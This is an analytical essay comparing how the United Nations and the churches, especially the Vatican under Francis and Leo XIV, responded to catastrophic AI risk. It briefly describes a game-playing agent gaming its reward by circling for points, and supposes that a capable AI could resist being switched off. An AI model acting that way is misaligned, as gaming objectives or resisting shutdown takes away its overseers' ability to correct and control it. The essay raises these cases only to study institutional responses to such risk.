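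Weak evidence best explains the UN's slowness before 2023, but not fully. The weapons talks show that diplomats would discuss a technology that barely existed if it resembled something they already regulated. Evidence alone also did not produce a quick response, since more than three years passed between ChatGPT's release and the panel's appointment. Once the panel existed, it responded to the Hugging Face attack within weeks. Most of the delay after 2022 therefore came from negotiating over who should examine the evidence. A standing panel in 2015 would have had less to report, but it could have followed the subject as the evidence grew.

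When the preliminary report came out, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). He was telling governments to stop waiting, but the remark also implies that before then they had some excuse for waiting.

### The pace of the climate panel

The obvious comparison is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Two UN agencies set it up in November 1988, and it completed its first report in August 1990.

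| | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 1896, Arrhenius | 2000, Joy |
| Stronger evidence | 1979, academy panel | 2022, ChatGPT |
| UN panel created | November 1988 | August 2025 |
| First report | August 1990 | July 2026 |
| Warning to first report | 94 years | 26 years |
| Evidence to first report | 11 years | Under 4 years |
| Creation to first report | 21 months | 10 months |

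The UN was faster on AI than on climate by all of these measures, even counting from I. J. Good in 1965. The comparison somewhat overstates the UN's speed, because the climate panel's first report was a full assessment, while the AI panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The AI panel could also draw on the international safety report that Bengio had chaired for the countries at the Bletchley summit, which it cited repeatedly. That voluntary group of governments had published its first full report in January 2025, almost 18 months before the UN's preliminary one.

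The AI panel works quickly partly because it is independent. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes the findings hard for them to disown. They don't have to approve the AI panel's findings, so its members can write more freely, but governments can also ignore the findings more easily. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose their authority unless they balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

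Governments' response to the climate report will be harder to match. Four months after receiving it, the Assembly opened negotiations on a treaty, which states signed in 1992. The AI panel will present its next report to a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue's chairs will then try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, for use in a later review of the Global Digital Compact. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

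## The churches: a moral mandate and a different reading of the danger

The United Nations had to wait for its member states to agree, but a pope can write about AI without anyone's permission. He leads a church of about 1.4 billion people that is used to thinking about the distant future, and he holds office for life, so he never faces re-election. If narrow mandates, short terms of office or fear for careers kept other institutions quiet about catastrophic AI risk, churches should have been among the first to speak. They took up AI early, but they were late to consider the possibility of catastrophe and have mostly worried about something else.

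### The Vatican under Francis

The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, published the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's food agency and an Italian minister signed it. Its six principles, which include transparency, impartiality and reliability, are mainly about AI already in use, and none deals with machines that might escape human control.

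The Vatican had good access to people who knew the argument that AI could be catastrophic. Stephen Hawking, who warned about AI in 2014, had belonged to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences since 1986, and the academy held a workshop on the power and limits of AI in 2016.

In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Pope Francis asked governments to agree on a binding treaty to regulate AI. That June he became the first pope to address a G7 summit, where he asked the leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons.

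About seven months later, the phrase "existential risk" appeared in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on human and artificial intelligence that two Vatican departments wrote and Francis approved in January 2025. The phrase comes in a passage on warfare, just after a discussion of weapons that choose their own targets. *Antiqua et Nova* says it is a small step from machines that kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction, and that some AI researchers therefore fear for the survival of "entire regions or even of humanity itself". It says this danger deserves serious attention, but in the next paragraph it calls misuse by malicious people "more immediate and pressing".

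In this note, existential risk means a risk from autonomous weapons. The researchers meant something broader, since the 2023 statement on extinction was about AI in general. But the note also mentions the technology's potential "to act in ways" that threaten humanity, which could include a machine doing harm that nobody ordered.

They mentioned AGI under other headings and did not connect it with this risk. One passage describes it as something researchers hope to build and others fear could "eclipse the human person". Another, about people who look to AI as a substitute for God, calls it "hypothetical". Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster* credits a later Vatican document on transhumanism, *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, with the first substantial mention of AGI in church teaching. That is fair only if the earlier passages were too brief to count as substantial.

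### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV became pope in May 2025 and devoted his first encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter, to AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026 and presented it ten days later, with the Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah among the speakers.

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV explains that developers "cultivated" today's AI systems more than they built them (paragraph 98). They create a framework in which the intelligence grows, so even they understand little of what happens inside. People who worry about alignment start from the same fact, because nobody can be sure what a system's goals are unless someone wrote them line by line. Leo concludes that the world needs more scientific research along with "moral and spiritual discernment".

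In the next paragraph, he denied that AI is intelligent in the human sense. He wrote that it has no body, feels neither joy nor pain, has no conscience, and does not understand what it produces. He described its so-called learning as a statistical adjustment to data and feedback.

He then wrote that adopting AI more slowly can be an act of "responsible care for the human family", because technology often develops faster than the laws and institutions that should govern it (106). People who worry about catastrophe complain of the same lag. But slower adoption would not by itself stop a company from training a more dangerous model. He came closer to that problem when he criticised the race for ever more powerful algorithms (110).

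Leo also argued that alignment, or giving machines good values, is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few" (107). He wanted open debate about which values to use, and politics strong enough to slow things down.

His most striking demand was to "disarm" AI, by which he meant ending the commercial and military race, rejecting the idea that technical power gives anyone a right to govern, and freeing the technology from monopolies (110). The Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) shows that he chose the strong word to attract attention and compared the task to nuclear disarmament. On weapons, he was more specific. He said people must be able to reconstruct how a system reached a decision and must never hand lethal or irreversible decisions to a machine (198–200).

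### The subject Leo left out

*What the Pope got wrong*, an opinion article on the AI news site Transformer, criticizes Leo for not discussing AGI or the catastrophic risks that leading scientists associate with it, and compares parts of the encyclical to "an AI ethics paper from 2022". In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström praised the paragraphs on cultivated AI and on alignment. But he found it bizarre that such a wide-ranging text never mentioned the risk of a misaligned superintelligence, and thought readers would conclude from the omission that the risk was too remote to matter.

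Others thought the critics wanted a different kind of document. Sister Susan Francois, a leader of a Catholic religious order, told The Verge (2026) that the encyclical was "not about AI" but about protecting people in the age of AI. Brian Boyd had more reason than most to be disappointed, because he works with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. He called the encyclical more a call to arms than a set of marching orders.

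The Vatican had heard the argument. *The race to AGI-pill the pope* (Hart, 2026) describes how the researcher John-Clark Levin and others tried to bring AGI to the pope's attention, an effort that took Levin inside the Vatican in late 2025. Activists also petitioned Leo before the encyclical came out, according to Transformer's *Can the Pope spur meaningful action on AI?* Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Vatican on AI, had already written that nobody should be allowed to develop superintelligence without enough oversight.

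Leo's reasons for leaving the subject out are a matter of guesswork. He wrote that he did not intend to treat AI comprehensively (97), and he warned against fuelling "unfounded fears" but did not name any (14). Häggström guesses that the reason lies in paragraph 99. He suggests that someone who thinks AI only imitates intelligence may easily assume it can never challenge humanity's position.

That is plausible as psychology, but one belief does not follow from the other. The agent that drove in circles collecting points in a boat-racing game understood nothing about boats or winning, yet it pursued the wrong goal very effectively. A far more capable system could resist being switched off even if it had no inner life.

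Leo's later remarks also count against the guess. On 28 September 2026, a reporter asked him about catastrophic risks from AI, which President Trump had recently called a hoax. Leo replied that experts' concerns were not "fake news" and that the world had to make sure AI never reached a point "where it could destroy humanity" (The Straits Times, *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'*, 2026). A month later, he quoted paragraph 99 again in a speech where he also said he preferred reliable systems to very powerful ones that nobody could adequately foresee or control, so by then, at least, he saw no conflict between the two ideas.

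Pope Leo may have thought differently in May, because the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic came between the encyclical and the press conference. He was not greatly alarmed in September either. Winfield's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’* quotes him as saying that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night.

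### If alignment succeeds

The encyclical can also be read as a considered judgement that people face a greater danger than runaway machines. Its argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A few private companies, some with more resources than many governments, control the data and computing power behind AI.
2. Every AI system reflects somebody's choices about what to measure, what to ignore and how to classify people.
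3. As AI takes over decisions about jobs, credit and public services, those companies impose their choices on everyone else.
4. More moral AI would not solve this, because the same few people would decide what counts as moral.

Leo was worried about what happens if developers succeed in giving AI the values they intend, while writers on catastrophic risk mostly fear that developers will fail to do so.

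The other danger in this reading is dehumanisation. Leo thought that people who make efficiency the measure of everything begin to see themselves as projects to optimise, and the old, the sick and the poor as failures (112–118). He kept returning to both themes. In August he warned Catholic legislators about the power of algorithms (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*), and in September he complained that societies now judge people by efficiency (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pope Leo at UNESCO*).

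An advantage of this case is that it does not depend on superintelligence, since companies already hold the power Leo described and software already sorts people. It also overlaps with the older warnings, since Bostrom's 2002 paper listed a lasting, repressive world government as an existential risk. But Leo's argument assumes that the few people at the top will stay in control of their machines, and it matters much less whose values they chose if they can't.

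The two readings support some of the same policies, such as independent oversight and an end to the race, but they conflict over access. Leo wanted to free AI from monopolies and give everyone the technology and the education to use it (109–110), while someone who fears misuse or loss of control may want as few people as possible to hold the most dangerous models.

### What doctrine does to the warning

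Christians believe that human beings alone are made in God's image. This belief affects where the church looks for the danger in AI. If a machine cannot have a conscience or bear responsibility, the responsibility must lie with the people who build and use it. Leo made this point in October when he opposed giving AI systems legal personhood, arguing that it would leave their victims facing "a faceless entity". A church that reasons this way will naturally say more about owners and generals than about an AI with aims of its own.

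Suspicion of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, probably mattered too. Leo argued that people who treat humanity as something to surpass will find it easier to regard some lives as less worthy (117). Several of those who first warned about superintelligence were transhumanists, including Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Church officials who came across the warning would often have found it alongside hopes of defeating death through technology, which they rejected. This may have made them less willing to listen, although no Vatican document gives it as a reason.

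Teaching on the end of history might seem a bigger obstacle, since Christians expect God, rather than a machine, to end it. A group of American evangelicals reasoned roughly this way in April 2019, in a statement of principles organised by the Southern Baptists' public policy arm. They expected AI to far surpass many human abilities, which few legislators were saying at the time. But they did not fear the future, because they believed that nothing people made could defeat God's plan.

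Popes who held the same belief have warned about other technologies. In February 1943, two and a half years before Hiroshima, Pius XII told the Pontifical Academy of Sciences that an uncontrolled nuclear explosion could be a catastrophe for the whole planet. Leo wrote of weapons "capable of destroying all of humanity" (194). Catholic doctrine evidently allows that humanity might destroy itself, so it cannot explain why the Vatican took so long to say this about AI.

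### Other churches

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on AI in June 2023. It asked leaders in government and industry to develop and regulate the technology with great care, and told believers to approach it with hope in God's final purposes instead of fear. But evangelicals draw different conclusions from their beliefs about the end times. In May 2025 two prominent pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Trump supporting AI that cures diseases but opposing smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control.

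The Church of England has a direct route into politics through the 26 bishops who sit in the House of Lords. One of them, Steven Croft of Oxford, served on the Lords committee that in 2018 judged the real risks of AI to be more mundane than superintelligence. His presence did not lead the committee to look further ahead than its other members wanted. The World Council of Churches, which has about 350 member churches, called on governments to regulate AI in June 2023, less than a month after the statement on extinction risk.

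Different religions have cooperated most on the Rome Call. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in January 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions signed it in July 2024. Religious figures have more often signed statements about superintelligence as individuals. Benanti and Moore both backed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public wanted it.

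### The comparison with 1891

Leo dated his encyclical to the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended factory workers and their right to form associations. He compared the two moments himself at the launch and thought the consequences of AI might be even greater.

| Technology | Starting point | Vatican response | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 1771, Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford | 1891, *Rerum Novarum* | 120 |
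| Nuclear fission | 1938, discovery | 1943, Pius XII's warning | 4 |
| AI in general | 2022, ChatGPT | 2026, *Magnifica Humanitas* | Under 4 |
| Catastrophic AI risk | 2000, Joy | 2025, *Antiqua et Nova* | 25 |

The first row makes the church look slower than it was, because Italy and much of Catholic Europe industrialised long after England. Even so, Britain limited children's hours in textile mills in 1833, so some legislatures were decades ahead of the pope. Transformer nonetheless credits *Rerum Novarum* with helping to inspire child labour laws, shorter working days and Europe's Christian Democratic parties. Those results show that a late response can do a lot of good when harm builds slowly and can be partly undone, which might not be true of a catastrophe.

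The nuclear comparison is more awkward for the Vatican. Scientists in Pius XII's own academy could explain the danger before it existed, and he spoke about it publicly. Francis also had an academy of scientists, which included Hawking. The difference may be that physicists in 1943 largely agreed on how a chain reaction worked, while AI researchers in 2016 disagreed about whether there was any danger.

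### Mandates, careers and messengers

The Catholic record counts against the simple version of the mandate view, in which institutions ignored the risk because it was nobody's job. A pope may speak about anything that threatens humanity, yet Rishi Sunak and António Guterres both spoke about extinction from AI before the Vatican did. The record fits a weaker version much better, in which institutions turn a new danger into one they already handle. The Vatican's drafters moved existential risk into the church's teaching on war, and Leo turned alignment into a question of social justice. In a July 2026 message, the Vatican (2026) named "the loss of human agency in critical areas" among the reasons for the encyclical. The message refers to Leo's speech at the launch, where he had talked about autonomous weapons and algorithms that deny people healthcare or work, so the phrase probably doesn't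 mean loss of control over AI, although it sounds like it.

Fear for careers is a poor explanation for the churches' slowness. Fortune (2026) reports that Olah said at the launch that the world needed "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend", and a pope fits that description about as well as anyone. Church leaders who had nothing to fear from voters or peer reviewers still said little about catastrophe before 2025. Careers could have mattered indirectly, because a church without its own AI researchers depends on outside experts, and some of them may have kept quiet to protect their careers.

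The view that institutions judge a warning by its source fits better. When Leo took the danger seriously in September, he referred to "many of the experts, specialists in AI", not to any argument about goals or self-preservation. The following month, the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute held a meeting for the Vatican's commission on AI. Marcus (2026) recalls in *Report from the Vatican* that Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell spoke there, and that Russell called the industry's current path untenable.

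Leo addressed the group later that day and did not include extinction among his five main points. He told them that people already knew many of the right ethical principles, and that the "most urgent" challenge, according to Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), was to find international institutions that could put them into practice.
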